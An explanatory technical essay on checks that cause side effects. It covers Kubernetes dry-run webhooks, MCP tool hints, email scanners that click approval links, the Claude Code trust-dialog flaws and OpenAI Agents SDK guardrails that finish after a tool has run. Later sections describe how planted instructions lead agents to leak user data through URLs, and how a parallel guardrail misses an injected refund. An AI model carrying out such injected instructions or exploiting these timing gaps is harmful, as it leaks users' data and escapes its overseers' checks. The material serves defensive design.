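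Webhooks can have wider effects, because they may run outside the cluster and do whatever their developers programmed. One might reserve a network address in the company's inventory or open a ticket with the security team. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* calls such changes "out-of-band" and requires webhook developers to provide a second program that periodically compares the outside records with the cluster and corrects them. Real requests need this as much as dry runs do, because a webhook reserves the address before anyone knows whether the request will succeed. A later webhook may still reject the request, or the server may lose power before the write. The correction is a form of compensation, and until it runs, the address is unavailable to others.

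A dry run also discloses the planned change, even though it skips the final write. The API server sends the complete object and the name of the user who submitted it for evaluation by every webhook registered for that kind of object, including any that another company operates.

### A flag and a declaration

KEP-576 dealt with the side effects in two ways. First, it added a flag to the information every admission controller receives, marking the request as a dry run. The Kubernetes developers then had to change each built-in controller that had side effects so that it would skip them when the flag was set. During a dry run, the quota controller can still compare the request with the remaining quota, but it doesn't deduct anything.

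The developers couldn't do this for webhooks, whose code belongs to other people. An old webhook would ignore the new flag and carry on reserving addresses. The proposal therefore required webhook authors to declare that their code handled rehearsals correctly, using a field with the values true and false. It noted that the project's own conventions advise against such fields because "many ideas start as boolean" and later need more options. This one soon did. The field that Kubernetes adopted, `sideEffects`, has two values in its current version:

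- `None` means that calling the webhook never has side effects.
- `NoneOnDryRun` means that calling it may have side effects, but that the webhook suppresses them when the flag marks the request as a rehearsal.

The API server rejects a dry-run request with the error code 400, "Bad Request", if the request would go to a webhook whose author hasn't declared either that it has no side effects or that it suppresses them during dry runs. The server doesn't call the webhook. If it skipped the webhook and ran the rest of the dry run, it might accept an object that the webhook would have refused.

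This caution can block a dry run even when a webhook only validates settings, as a user of Elastic's software found. Elastic makes the search engine Elasticsearch and an operator, a program that manages Elasticsearch on Kubernetes and installs webhooks to validate its settings. In *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a thread on Elastic's forum, the user reports that Kubernetes rejected a dry run because one of these webhooks "does not support dry run". All nine of the operator's webhooks had the `sideEffects` field set to `Unknown`, a value that an older version of the field allowed. The reply explained that one installation method set the field correctly, but the other did not because it used a single file for every supported version of Kubernetes, and some of those versions were too old to recognize the field. Users who had installed the operator the second way had to edit the webhook definition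 themselves.

Nothing in the thread suggests that the webhooks had any side effects. Kubernetes blocked the dry run because a line was missing from a configuration file, though it would have accepted the real change. An agent, or a person in a hurry, may well conclude that the dry run is broken and make the change without one.

The remedy in the thread also shows how little the field proves. The user could make the dry run work by typing `None` into a file, and this would have worked even if the webhooks had been sending emails. The API server can't observe what a webhook does elsewhere, so it relies on the declaration. Kubernetes guarantees in its documentation that dry runs have no side effects, but for webhooks that guarantee depends on a promise by each author, or by whoever last edited the configuration. An author can break that promise by accident, for example by adding a logging service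 to a webhook two years after declaring `None` and forgetting that the declaration exists.

### Fidelity and effects

Suppressing side effects can also make a dry run less accurate. If the address-reserving webhook skips the reservation, it may approve the dry run even though no free addresses are left. The Kubernetes documentation also warns users not to rely on certain values in the response. The unique identifier, any randomly generated name and the network port of a service will probably be different in the real run, so an agent that opens the firewall for the port it saw in the dry run may open the wrong one. If an administrator has configured the API server to carry on without a webhook that fails to respond, a dry run may pass during an outage and the real request may fail once the webhook is working again.

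The dry run also stops before Kubernetes acts on the object. In Knative, an add-on for running web services on Kubernetes, the add-on's own webhooks take part in a dry run but external systems do not, according to Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*. Kubernetes starts no programs, and Knative doesn't look up the software package that the service is supposed to run, so a dry run can succeed even if the package doesn't exist.

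Terraform, an infrastructure tool, leaves the details of each cloud service to plugins called *providers*, which run on the user's machine with the user's credentials. When someone runs `terraform plan`, the providers read the current state of the infrastructure and work out what would have to change. Terraform doesn't submit the change to the cloud service during planning, so nothing there can reject it the way a Kubernetes webhook could. But planning does run the providers' code, and a configuration can include a step that runs any program its author names, though the program is expected only to read. Terraform also normally locks its record of the infrastructure while it plans, so a colleague who wants to make a change has to wait.

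The prediction's accuracy depends on the providers. Agent-First CLI describes a past fault in which plans sometimes omitted changes that providers calculated only during execution. An agent might approve a plan to change three resources and then see five change. The guide attributes this to the general practice of writing the rehearsal and the real operation as separate pieces of code, which diverge over time. It recommends using the same code for both, with a guard around the lines that write to disk, send messages or make network calls.

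Kubernetes mostly follows this advice, except for the part about network calls. A webhook returns its response over the network, so skipping the call during a dry run would remove the information the user wanted. The choice among the three rehearsals therefore depends on how much of the real system should take part.

| Rehearsal | What takes part | What it can miss | Effects it can have |
|---|---|---|---|
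| kubectl on the user's machine (`--dry-run=client`) | The user's copy of kubectl | Server defaults, quotas, changes and refusals by webhooks | Practically none |
| Terraform's plan | Provider plugins and live data, read only | Changes and refusals that arise only during the real run | Use of request quotas, a lock on Terraform's record, anything the plugins' code does |
| Kubernetes on the server (`--dry-run=server`) | Every step except the final write | Generated values, effects that webhooks suppress, what the cluster does with the object | Disclosure to webhooks, and any side effect a webhook's author wrongly declared absent |

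A local dry run catches spelling mistakes without calling the live webhooks, so it makes sense for an agent to run it first and send only files that pass to the server-side dry run. Command names don't reliably show which kind is running. `kubectl diff`, for example, performs a server-side dry run, including webhook calls, to produce one of the two texts it compares, though its name suggests only a comparison.

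### Hints about what a tool does

Most tools that agents use have no dry-run mode, so the software around the agent has to decide from a description whether a call is harmless. Many of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents discover and call tools provided by separate programs called *servers*. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

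Since 2025, MCP servers have been able to attach four hints to each tool, indicating whether it is read-only, whether its changes may be destructive rather than only additive, whether it is idempotent, and whether it interacts with the outside world. A *host*, the application in which the agent runs, can use them to skip an approval request for a read-only tool or to repeat an idempotent call after a lost connection. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the defaults as deliberately cautious, since a host should assume that a tool without hints can modify and destroy things, is unsafe to repeat, and interacts with the outside world.

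The hints resemble `sideEffects`, but a missing declaration stops a dry run in Kubernetes, while MCP hints have no effect unless the host's developers have written code that acts on them. The hints are also harder to trust, because people combine MCP servers from many publishers in one session, whereas an administrator usually picks the webhooks in a cluster. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), therefore says that hosts "**MUST** consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers." It also says that a person should always be able to refuse a call, but it doesn't require any particular mechanism.

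The protocol's designers argued about whether this leaves the hints with any purpose. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, wondered how a host could use information it knew it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer thought hosts should ignore hints from untrusted servers entirely. The eventual compromise let each host decide how much weight to give them. The blog post now recommends asking whether any proposed addition is "a hint or a contract". A label that is useful only when true needs to be a contract, enforced by something other than a label, such as network controls or a sandbox, a confined environment in which a program can reach only what its operator allows. The read-only hint is doubtful by that test, because its main use is to skip an approval request, which is safe only if the hint is true.

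### How accurate the hints are

Many tools have no hints. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from those in the official registry that run on the user's own machine. Only 195 of them started and answered, and 58.8 percent of their 2,766 tools had no hints. Developers tended to decide about hints once for a whole server. Among the servers with tools, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had them on none.

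*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found at least one hint on 74 percent of 98,291 tools on remote servers. But a single publisher accounted for 45 percent of all the tools and had filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share falls to 53 percent. Both studies recorded the declared hints and did not test whether they were true.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, collected the source code of 1,000 MCP projects, used a simple program to pick out tools that looked destructive, and had language models read the code of a sample. The models judged 269 tools to be destructive. The researchers then considered a scenario in which every host asked for approval unless a tool's hints described it as read-only or non-destructive. After weighting the sample to represent the registry, they estimated that 5.4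 percent of the destructive tools would still run without anyone's approval, because they carried one of these hints and their servers did not ask for confirmation either.

That figure is uncertain in both directions. The program that picked out candidates had missed most of the destructive tools, and including them raises the figure to at least 10.6 percent across all hosts. But two people who checked some of the models' judgments considered a few of the "destructive" actions reversible, such as renaming a project. The percentage also covers all destructive tools, including the many with no hints, so the error rate among those with hints must be higher. Even at 5.4 percent, a host that skips approval based on a hint would let through about one destructive tool in nineteen.

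Ignoring the hints would be worse, at least for now. Under their default settings, 25 popular open-source applications enforce no approval in 60.7 percent of their pairings with destructive tools, and the cautious rule would cut this to 5.4 percent. The rule would also interrupt users more often. Among tools that looked destructive but turned out to be harmless, the share of pairings in which the user has to answer a question would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. At present the hint for destructive tools hardly matters, because setting it changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts and development kits that Yao and colleagues examined.

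One MCP server for managing Kubernetes can ask the user to confirm a risky operation. If the host cannot relay the question, the server runs the operation by default. Kubernetes itself does the opposite with dry runs, rejecting a request if a webhook it would call has not declared its side effects. The stakes are lower there, however, because the request is only a dry run.

Models also rely on the written description of each tool, which can be wrong in the same way. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools. Let Φ stand for what a tool does and Ψ for the set of its effects on its surroundings, each as claimed in the description and as actually found in the code. A description is inconsistent if

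Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim.

The second condition allows a description to mention an effect that never occurs, but not to leave out one that does. Their example is a weather tool that returns the forecast but also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and sends the query to an analytics service. The tool's author may sincerely consider it read-only, much as the HTTP standard classifies a page request as safe even though the server logs it.

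A language model judged each pair of description and code twice, first for whether the two were consistent and then for any inconsistency it could find, and a further step settled disagreements. It found a mismatch in 9.93 percent of tools, or about 1,900. Most of these were errors about function, especially descriptions that overstated what the code could do, so well below one in ten tools had undeclared side effects. When a checker calls a tool, an undeclared side effect changes the system, whereas an exaggerated description usually only makes the call fail.

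### What a label cannot express

Even when accurate, MCP's four hints can't indicate whether a tool lets an agent see or control an effect before it becomes final, such as through a price quote, a dry run or a hold that expires. Trofimov and Novikov list this ability as one an agent needs to avoid acting too early. A tool's author can add a dry-run option to its inputs, but each host then needs separate information about that option.

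A dry-run option also fits badly with a fixed label. A tool that deletes files when `dry_run` is false and only lists them when it is true is destructive or harmless depending on the call, but its author has to choose one label. The host will ask for approval of every dry run if the tool is labeled destructive, and will let real deletions through without asking if it is labeled harmless. A Model Context Protocol working group is considering hints that a server would supply at run time. These could distinguish the two calls, but the host would have to contact the server to get them and would still have to trust that they were accurate.

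Checking a label against behaviour requires watching the tool run. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes software that does this for coding agents. The agent's model declares what kind of action it is taking before each command, and the software then compares the declaration with what happened to the files. In one example, the model declares a read-only experiment, but its command edits a test file. The software records the contradiction in a log outside the agent's workspace, where the model can't alter it. It issues a milder warning if a command declared read-only merely contains an operation that could change something.

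The same method could expose a Kubernetes webhook with a false `None` declaration if an administrator ran the webhook in a test cluster and recorded every connection it made during a dry run. However, the method works only on software the administrator can observe, and many MCP tools run on their publishers' machines. The method also detects a false declaration only after the tool has made the change.

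## Security checks that open the link or run the code they inspect

Email security scanners can check a link against a list of known malicious sites, but the list won't include a fake login page that went up this morning. Many scanners therefore open the link and examine what comes back. Security engineers call this *detonating* the link.

According to Microsoft, Safe Links, the link checker in its Defender product for business email, scans the links in a message before delivery and normally checks them again when the recipient clicks. The later check is there because an attacker can send a link to a harmless page and replace the page after the message passes the first scan. If an address has no established reputation, Safe Links opens it in the background in an isolated environment.

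### How a scanner uses up a one-time link

Opening a link to check it doesn't affect most pages. It causes problems when opening the link performs an action, such as logging someone in or unblocking an account.

Auth0 provides login systems for other companies' websites. If someone enters too many wrong passwords, it can block the account and email the owner a link that removes the block. Auth0's *Brute-Force Unblock Link in Emails Consumed by Security Scanners* (2024) describes what happens if a scanner gets to the email first:

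1. The scanner opens the link, which sends a GET request to Auth0's server.
2. The server treats the request as the owner's click, lifts the block and marks the link as used.
3. The owner clicks the link and gets the error "The URL can be used only once."
4. The account is in fact unblocked, though the error message gives no hint of it.

The owner has lost only a few minutes. But the link was also meant to confirm that the owner wanted the block lifted. If the wrong passwords came from someone trying to break in, the scanner has lifted the block without anyone deciding to.

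When a scanner opens a single-use login link, the user can't log in. *Magic Links and issues with tokens expiring, security issues*, a thread on the forum of the app-building service Bubble, begins with a developer whose customers used corporate Outlook accounts. The scanner used up each link before the customer could, so the customer got an error or nothing happened. The developer then sent customers to an intermediate page that forwarded them automatically after one second. This worked only for a while. Apart from asking each customer's IT department for an exemption, the only thing that helped after that was a page with a button the customer had to press.

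### Approvals that nobody gave

Many companies also let people approve requests by clicking a link in an email. ServiceNow's *Approve delete email requests for the Microsoft Exchange Online integration* (2025) describes one such process. A security analyst asks to delete suspicious messages from the company's mailboxes, and every member of an approval group receives an email with one link to approve the request and another to reject it. Clicking "approve" starts the deletion. A company could handle an agent's requests the same way. If such a link works without a login, a scanner that opens it can approve the request before any person has read it.

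*Possible major problem with MS Defender scanning/clicking links* (Kwitny, 2023) describes a case in which Defender approved and rejected business workflows by clicking links in emails. Kwitny's organization emailed people links for approving or rejecting workflow steps. In July 2023, the workflows started to come back approved as soon as the emails arrived. "Approve" was the first link in each email and "Reject" the second. When Kwitny swapped them, the workflows came back rejected. Kwitny then logged the visitors' IP addresses and traced the clicks to Defender.

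Swapping the links was a good test because a person who wanted to approve a request would have looked for the right word, whereas if a program opened the links in order, the first one would determine the outcome.

Another forum member objected that the process had no authorization, since anyone who guessed a link could use it. Kwitny replied that each link contained a long random identifier, so nobody could guess it. The identifier keeps strangers out, but the scanner took the link from the email itself. Opening the link proves only that the visitor has access to the email, but the workflow software treated it as the approver's decision.

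Other companies have reported the same problem. Email scanners have approved purchase orders, as Bolba explains in *Order approval email states the order has already been approved*, a help page for purchasing software. Built's *Preventing Buttons from Being Auto-Clicked in Emailed PTO Requests* describes leave requests that seem to have been decided before the manager sees them. At Pomona College, mailing list moderators could approve a message just by opening the notification in Outlook on the web, because link previews were on by default.

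A false approval may be worse for oversight than a missing one, because the record suggests that a person looked at the request. In ServiceNow's process, once one member of the group approves a request, it changes to "No Longer Required" for the others. If a scanner had given that approval, the others could reasonably assume that a colleague had read the request.

### A page with a button

The usual fix is to split the click into two steps. Opening the link sends a GET request, which only displays a page describing the decision. Pressing a button on that page sends a POST request, which makes the change. This follows HTTP's rule that GET should be safe. A scanner can open the page repeatedly without approving anything, provided it doesn't press the button.

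Auth0 announced a version of this change in June 2025 and began removing the old behaviour from its customers' production systems on April 13, 2026. According to Auth0's *End-of-Life Rollout for the Uncustomizable Brute-force Protection Unblock Email Flow*, opening the new unblock link returns a form, and the server lifts the block only when it receives the submitted form. However, the form submits itself in any browser that runs JavaScript. This saves the owner a click, but it gives less protection than a button that someone has to press, because a scanner that runs the page's scripts could still lift the block. The Bubble developer's forwarding page also relied on scanners not doing everything a browser does, and it stopped working.

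Requiring a login is stronger still, because the scanner has the email but not the password. Atlassian's *Prevent automatic Approval/Decline due to email security scanner link clicks*, a change request for its customer service software, recommends this as a workaround until the company adds a confirmation step. The drawback is extra work for approvers. Bolba notes that the purchasing software's setting forces every user to log in, including those whose email has no scanner.

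The other common remedy is to exempt certain messages from scanning. Kwitny did this with a rule that let every email from the workflow system's address bypass the phishing checks. It seemed to work, but Kwitny acknowledged that an outsider could forge that address and get past the scanner too.

People disagree about whether the scanners or the links should change. L-Soft's *How can I prevent content inspection services from triggering LISTSERV confirmation links* calls automatic link-following "inherently unsafe," but L-Soft makes mailing-list software that uses confirmation links, so it has an interest in the answer. Under the HTTP standard, the link's designer is at fault. The designer is also better placed to fix the problem, because one change protects users of every scanner that doesn't press buttons.

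### Asking about a certificate

A checker can avoid opening a link by querying another service about it, but the query reveals what the user is about to open. Browsers revealed users' destinations this way for years when they checked website certificates.

A certificate is a signed document in which an organization called a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to a particular website. A certificate can be valid for up to 398 days, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, but the authority can revoke it earlier, for instance if someone steals the key. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser that receives a certificate checks with the authority whether it has been revoked. The authority therefore learns which website the person at a given IP address is visiting.

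Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit certificate authority, turned off its OCSP service on August 6, 2025, mainly for this reason. It did not keep records of the queries, but Aas (2025) explains in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that an authority might keep them by accident, or the law might compel it to collect them. The service also took substantial resources to run. At its peak earlier that year, it handled about 340 billion requests a month, or more than 140,000 a second. A content delivery network (servers that answer on another's behalf) absorbed most of them, but 15,000 a second still reached Let's Encrypt's own machines.

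Shutting down a service that so many programs consult could have caused widespread failures. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* set out a schedule to prevent this. From May 7, new certificates no longer contained the address of the OCSP service. By August, every certificate that did contain it had expired, so browsers no longer needed to contact the service.

Let's Encrypt now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead. A browser that downloads a whole list doesn't reveal which entry it needs. The full lists are large, so other browsers with similar systems store only a small fraction of all revocations and have to guess which ones matter most. Mozilla's *Fast, private and secure (pick three)* announced in 2025 that Firefox had begun using a more compact format, CRLite, with version 142. According to Mozilla, CRLite stores every revocation on the user's machine and needs about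 300 kilobytes of updates a day. The browser can then check a certificate without telling anyone, but it won't learn of a new revocation until its next update.

### Private links on a public website

OCSP disclosed to the certificate authority which sites people visited, and some security tools have disclosed private links to everyone. Many of these tools use urlscan.io, a service that opens a link and stores a screenshot of the page, the page's contents and every request made while it loaded. The user, or the user's software, decides whether the result is public, unlisted or private, and anyone can search the public results.

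*urlscan.io's SOAR spot* (Positive Security, 2022) reports that a search found password reset links, shared documents, contracts awaiting signature and invoices with people's addresses. The security firm began investigating after GitHub, a site where programmers store code, notified customers of a leak in February 2022. An automated process at GitHub had sent urlscan.io the addresses of websites built from private projects, which exposed the projects' names.

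To find out where the other links came from, the researchers emailed 23 people whose addresses they had found in the results, sending each a link that existed nowhere else. Nine of the 23 links appeared on urlscan.io, most of them immediately. The next day they sent 24 more messages, and 12 of those links appeared. The researchers wrote only to people whose links had already leaked, so these proportions are a poor guide to email users in general. But the test showed that security software was still automatically publishing links from private email.

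Software that did this could put a person's accounts at risk, as well as the privacy of a document. Anyone could request a password reset in that person's name and then find the reset link among the public scans.

One employer traced the leak of a new hire's work contract to a misconfigured script that was still in development. In another case, an integration for a Palo Alto Networks security product had a new option that defaulted to "public" and overrode the customer's other privacy settings until its developers fixed it in May 2022. Positive Security also points out that urlscan.io's prices and quotas gave customers a reason to choose public scans.

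After receiving the findings, urlscan.io contacted customers with many public scans, made the default visibility easier to see, and let teams limit how public their scans could be. It also began deleting results that matched the patterns in the report. Deletion is a form of compensation, but it can't remove copies that somebody has already made.

The leak also shows a weakness in the button remedy. A link that expires on its first visit is useless by the time a scan publishes it, but one that stays valid until someone presses a button still works for the owner and for anyone who finds it on urlscan.io. Positive Security therefore recommends that password reset links and similar links expire quickly, and that pages that open without a login show as little personal information as possible.

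### Looking up part of a hash

Local lists would prevent such leaks, but they have trouble keeping up with malicious websites. When Google (2024) changed how its Chrome browser checks addresses, it explained that the list keeps growing and that some devices lack the resources to store it or don't receive updates often enough. Chrome now combines local data with a live query that discloses only part of what it is looking up.

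The query relies on a *hash*, a number of fixed length that a program computes from an address. The same address always gives the same hash, but the hash doesn't contain the address in readable form. Google's *Real Time Mode* and a summary by 9to5Google describe the procedure:

1. The browser looks in a local store of hashes of sites that are probably harmless. If the site is there, it consults only its local threat lists.
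2. Otherwise, it computes the hash of the address and sends Google just the first part, called the *prefix*.
3. Google returns the full hashes of all known unsafe addresses that start with this prefix.
4. The browser compares them with the full hash on the user's machine and shows a warning if one matches.

The browser also hashes shortened forms of the address, such as the site's name alone, so a single entry can cover a whole site even if each visitor receives a different link.

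Because many addresses share a prefix, Google can't be sure which one the user is visiting. A prefix of *b* bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so if there are *N* addresses, an average of *N*/2ᵇ share each prefix. With 32 bits and a trillion addresses, that is about 233. But if one of the 233 is a major bank and the rest are obscure pages, Google can easily guess that the user is visiting the bank.

Chrome therefore sends the query through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which can see the user's IP address but can't read the encrypted prefix. Google then decrypts the prefix without receiving the IP address. Google acknowledges in its documentation that this works only if the two companies don't collude.

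An email scanner that used this method would never consume a one-time link, because it wouldn't open the link. But it would miss any malicious site that Google hadn't yet identified. Scanners still open pages, despite the side effects, because doing so can catch new malicious sites.

### How OpenAI's agents decide whether to open a link

A checker that opens a link to see whether it is safe can leak an agent's private data. A web address can carry arbitrary text after the site's name, and websites usually log the addresses that visitors request. An attacker can plant instructions on a page that lead an agent to try to open an address containing the user's email address or the title of a private document. If the checker opens that address first, the data is sent to the site's log, where the attacker can read it.

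OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that doesn't contact the site. OpenAI has a crawler, a program that finds public web pages by following links, which has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent opens an address automatically, OpenAI's software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. The agent can open the address if it is there. Otherwise, the software either prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning and lets them decide.

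The reasoning is that an address the crawler found on its own is unlikely to contain anything from this user's conversation. The method does not test whether the site is reputable. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites, but many trusted sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere, so an attacker could use such a link to pass the check. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, and people who see many warnings learn to click through them.

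*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), a later article by OpenAI, says that the same mechanism covers page visits in its Atlas browser as well as searches and page visits in its research agent. When the mechanism detects that information from the conversation would go to an outside party, it may show the user that information and ask for confirmation. In most cases OpenAI knows of, the model refuses the attacker's instructions, so the check isn't needed.

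The check should also reduce the problem with one-time links. An approval link in a private email normally doesn't appear on the public web, so an agent would have to ask before opening it, unless the link had leaked onto a public page and the crawler had found it there.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, some sites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and users must confirm every link to those sites. The check can therefore cause some of the warning fatigue that OpenAI wanted to avoid. OpenAI also notes that the check can't establish whether a page is truthful or contains further planted instructions.

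The check also doesn't stop every leak. An agent that chooses among *n* public pages can convey up to log₂ *n* bits by its choice, even though each address passes the check. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that OpenAI acknowledges this kind of bypass. The blog's author, who reported the original problem to OpenAI in 2023, considers the new check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. He suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that repeated visits in one session send nothing to the site. He also warns that each product team has to remember to use the check, since an earlier version was missing from OpenAI's apps for macOS and iOS.

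### A version query that ran the project's code

Inspecting code can also mean running it, which is more dangerous than opening a link. Malware scanners often run a suspicious program on purpose to see what it does, and in one safety test a scanner ran a package a model had made. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run a project's code by accident while still waiting for permission.

When a user starts Claude Code in a new folder, they see the dialog "Do you trust the files in this folder?" Accepting it allows Claude Code to execute files in the folder without another prompt. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) records that an earlier wording of the dialog did not make this clear, and that Anthropic changed it.

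Before version 1.0.39, Claude Code also checked Yarn's version number at startup. Yarn is a package manager, a program that installs the outside code a JavaScript project needs. From version 2 onward, Yarn supports plugins, pieces of code that can change how its commands behave. CIRCL's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution via Plugin Autoloading* (2025), a copy of the original advisory, explains that Yarn loaded and ran these plugins even when it was only reporting its version number. The plugins could come from the project folder, which the user had not yet agreed to trust.

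Running the project's plugins would have been within the permission given if the user had accepted the dialog first. But the query came first, so the code could already have run by the time a user read the warning carefully and refused. In the terms used earlier for monitors, the safeguard was unsound because Claude Code's own startup check broke the policy that no project code may run before the user accepts.

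Two entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities cover the flaw. MITRE's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution via Plugin Autoloading* (2025), the September 2025 record for CVE-2025-59828, applies to Yarn 2.0 and later, but not to Yarn Classic, the first generation of the program. MITRE's *Claude Code vulnerable to command execution prior to startup trust dialog* (2025), the November record for CVE-2025-65099, refers to Yarn 3.0 and later. Claude Code version 1.0.39 fixed both. Users on standard updates received the fix automatically, and others had to update manually.

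Both MITRE records rate the severity at 7.7 out of 10 ("High") under version 4.0 of the common scoring system. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59828* (2025) and *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) give 9.8 ("Critical") under the older version 3.1. The scores differ partly because GitLab's rating assumes that an attack needs no action by the user, while MITRE's records count the user's passive involvement and note that certain conditions must hold. The lower score seems more accurate, because somebody had to start Claude Code in a malicious folder on a machine with an affected version of Yarn. The potential damage was serious on either scale, since an attacker's code could read and change whatever the user could. When the records came out, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation of either vulnerability.

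### Reading a file and running a program

A checker that reads a file interprets the contents with its own code. The file's author controls what the checker sees, but can't directly make the computer do anything unless the checker's code has a fault. A checker that runs a program gives control to that program and any plugins and settings it loads. Even if the checker runs the program only to get its version number, the program can do other things before printing it.

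A coding agent may need to know the version of a package manager before the user has accepted the project. It can wait, which is safest but delays whatever depends on the answer. It can read the version from a file, though the file may name a different version from the one installed. It can also run the package manager in an empty folder, away from the project's plugins, but the project may specify its own version, so this answer could be wrong too. A sandbox without network access or private files would let the agent run the package manager inside the project and limit the damage, but it would take more setup and start more slowly.

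Reading a project's files is safe only if their contents can't control the check. OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) describes a later flaw, fixed in version 2.1.53, in which Claude Code read a project's settings before deciding whether to show the trust dialog, and those settings could make it skip the dialog. The project's author could therefore influence the check without first running any code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes another flaw that again let project code run before the user had accepted the dialog. Moving one command later in the startup can still leave other parts of the project taking effect too early.

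Language models make the distinction between reading and running less clear, because a model may follow instructions in the text it reads. An ordinary program can search a file for a version number and ignore everything else. If the agent gives the whole file to the model, a planted sentence may lead the model to call a tool, even though no code in the file has run. Before the user accepts a project, it is therefore safer for the agent to extract specific values with ordinary code and keep the rest of the text away from the model.

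## Guardrails that finish too late and approval pauses that repeat actions

Claude Code's startup query ran before the user had answered the trust dialog. Two widely used frameworks for building agents also have problems with the order of events. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, an automatic check can finish after the action it should have stopped. In LangGraph, a pause for approval can make an earlier action happen again. In both cases the check gives the right answer, but nothing coordinates its timing with that of the action's effects.

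### A refund that leaves before the alarm

The Agents SDK, which OpenAI first released in March 2025, calls a model, runs the tools the model selects, and repeats until the model gives a final answer. Developers can add *guardrails*, automatic checks that can stop a run or a tool call. An input guardrail examines the user's message, often by running a second, cheaper model on it. If the guardrail finds a violation, the SDK raises an error and halts the run.

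By default, the SDK starts the guardrail and the agent at the same time. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a documentation page for the JavaScript version, warns that by the time the guardrail triggers, the model "may already have consumed tokens or run tools."

Suppose a shop's support agent can issue refunds, and a guardrail checks for messages that try to persuade the agent to break the shop's rules. Someone sends such a message and asks for 120 dollars. The guardrail needs 800 milliseconds, the agent needs 500 to decide on the refund, and the payment service pays immediately.

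| Time | Guardrail | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Starts examining the message | Starts working on the message |
| 500 ms | Still working | Calls the refund tool, and the money leaves |
| 800 ms | Raises the alarm | Stops, because the SDK halts the run |

The guardrail classified the message correctly, but the run stopped 300 milliseconds after the money was sent, so the shop can only ask for it back. To someone who reads only the guardrail's log, this will look like a blocked fraud attempt.

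The guardrail is too late if the agent makes its first harmful tool call before the check finishes. Both times vary, so the guardrail may stop a harmful message on one run and miss the same message on another. An agent that looks up the order first might not reach the refund until 1,500 milliseconds, which gives the guardrail plenty of time. If the shop then switches to a faster model, the refund may again happen before the check finishes, even though the guardrail hasn't changed.

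Testing can easily miss this. A test that sends a forbidden message and confirms that the SDK raises the error will pass whether or not the refund went through, so it also has to check the payment service for a refund.

### From user reports to a blocking mode

Within a month of the first release, a developer writing as rach (2025) proposed a code change titled *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*. The example was an agent with access to a file system and a guardrail against deleting files. A maintainer closed the proposal three days later, calling the existing behaviour intended and documented. Developers who wanted the guardrail to finish first could run it in their own code and then start the agent. When rach asked for the reason, the maintainer cited latency, since the agent has already made progress if the guardrail finds nothing wrong.

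*Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, a report by the user adeelmc, describes behavior that is harder to defend. In version 0.1.0, from June 2025, tools still ran after the guardrail had raised its error. In the refund example, the guardrail would finish at 400 milliseconds and the refund would still go out at 500. The agent probably carried on because Python's usual function for running tasks side by side doesn't cancel the others when one fails.

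OpenAI dealt with these problems separately. It released version 0.6.0 of the SDK on November 18, 2025, nearly eight months after the proposal about deleted files (OpenAI, 2026). This version added a `run_in_parallel` setting to input guardrails, according to the release notes on NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates. If the developer sets `run_in_parallel` to false, the agent doesn't start until the guardrail has finished.

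Fixes for agents that kept running after a guardrail triggered came in 2026. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0* records that the February release cancels the model's task when a parallel guardrail triggers. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* lists a further fix in April for streamed runs, where tools could keep running after the SDK had detected a violation. The JavaScript version had a related fault, and NewReleases' *github openai/openai-agents-js v0.4.13* reports that this release made non-streamed runs wait for parallel guardrails before settling the agent's turn.

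The fixes can prevent new tool calls from starting after a guardrail trips, but they can't undo calls that started earlier. Version 0.8.0 also moved ordinary Python tools onto separate threads, according to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*. Python has no safe way to stop a running thread from outside. Even if it did, the SDK couldn't recall a refund request that had already reached the payment service.

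Parallel execution remained the default, so a developer who upgraded without noticing the new setting kept the old behaviour. The changelog lists no change to the default up to version 0.13.0, and Arcjet, which sells a competing product, still described parallel execution as the default in a comparison reviewed in late September 2026.

### What waiting costs

As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking guardrails "when the cost or risk of starting the main agent is too high" and parallel ones "when lower latency matters more than avoiding speculative work." Such work is done before anyone knows whether it will be needed or allowed, and it is harmless only if the system can discard it. The guide's sample code turns parallel execution off.

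If the agent needs *a* milliseconds for its whole reply, a user waits max(*g*, *a*) with a parallel guardrail and *g* + *a* with a blocking one, so blocking adds min(*g*, *a*). If the refund agent takes 2,000 milliseconds in total, blocking raises the wait from 2.0 seconds to 2.8 for every customer, including the honest ones.

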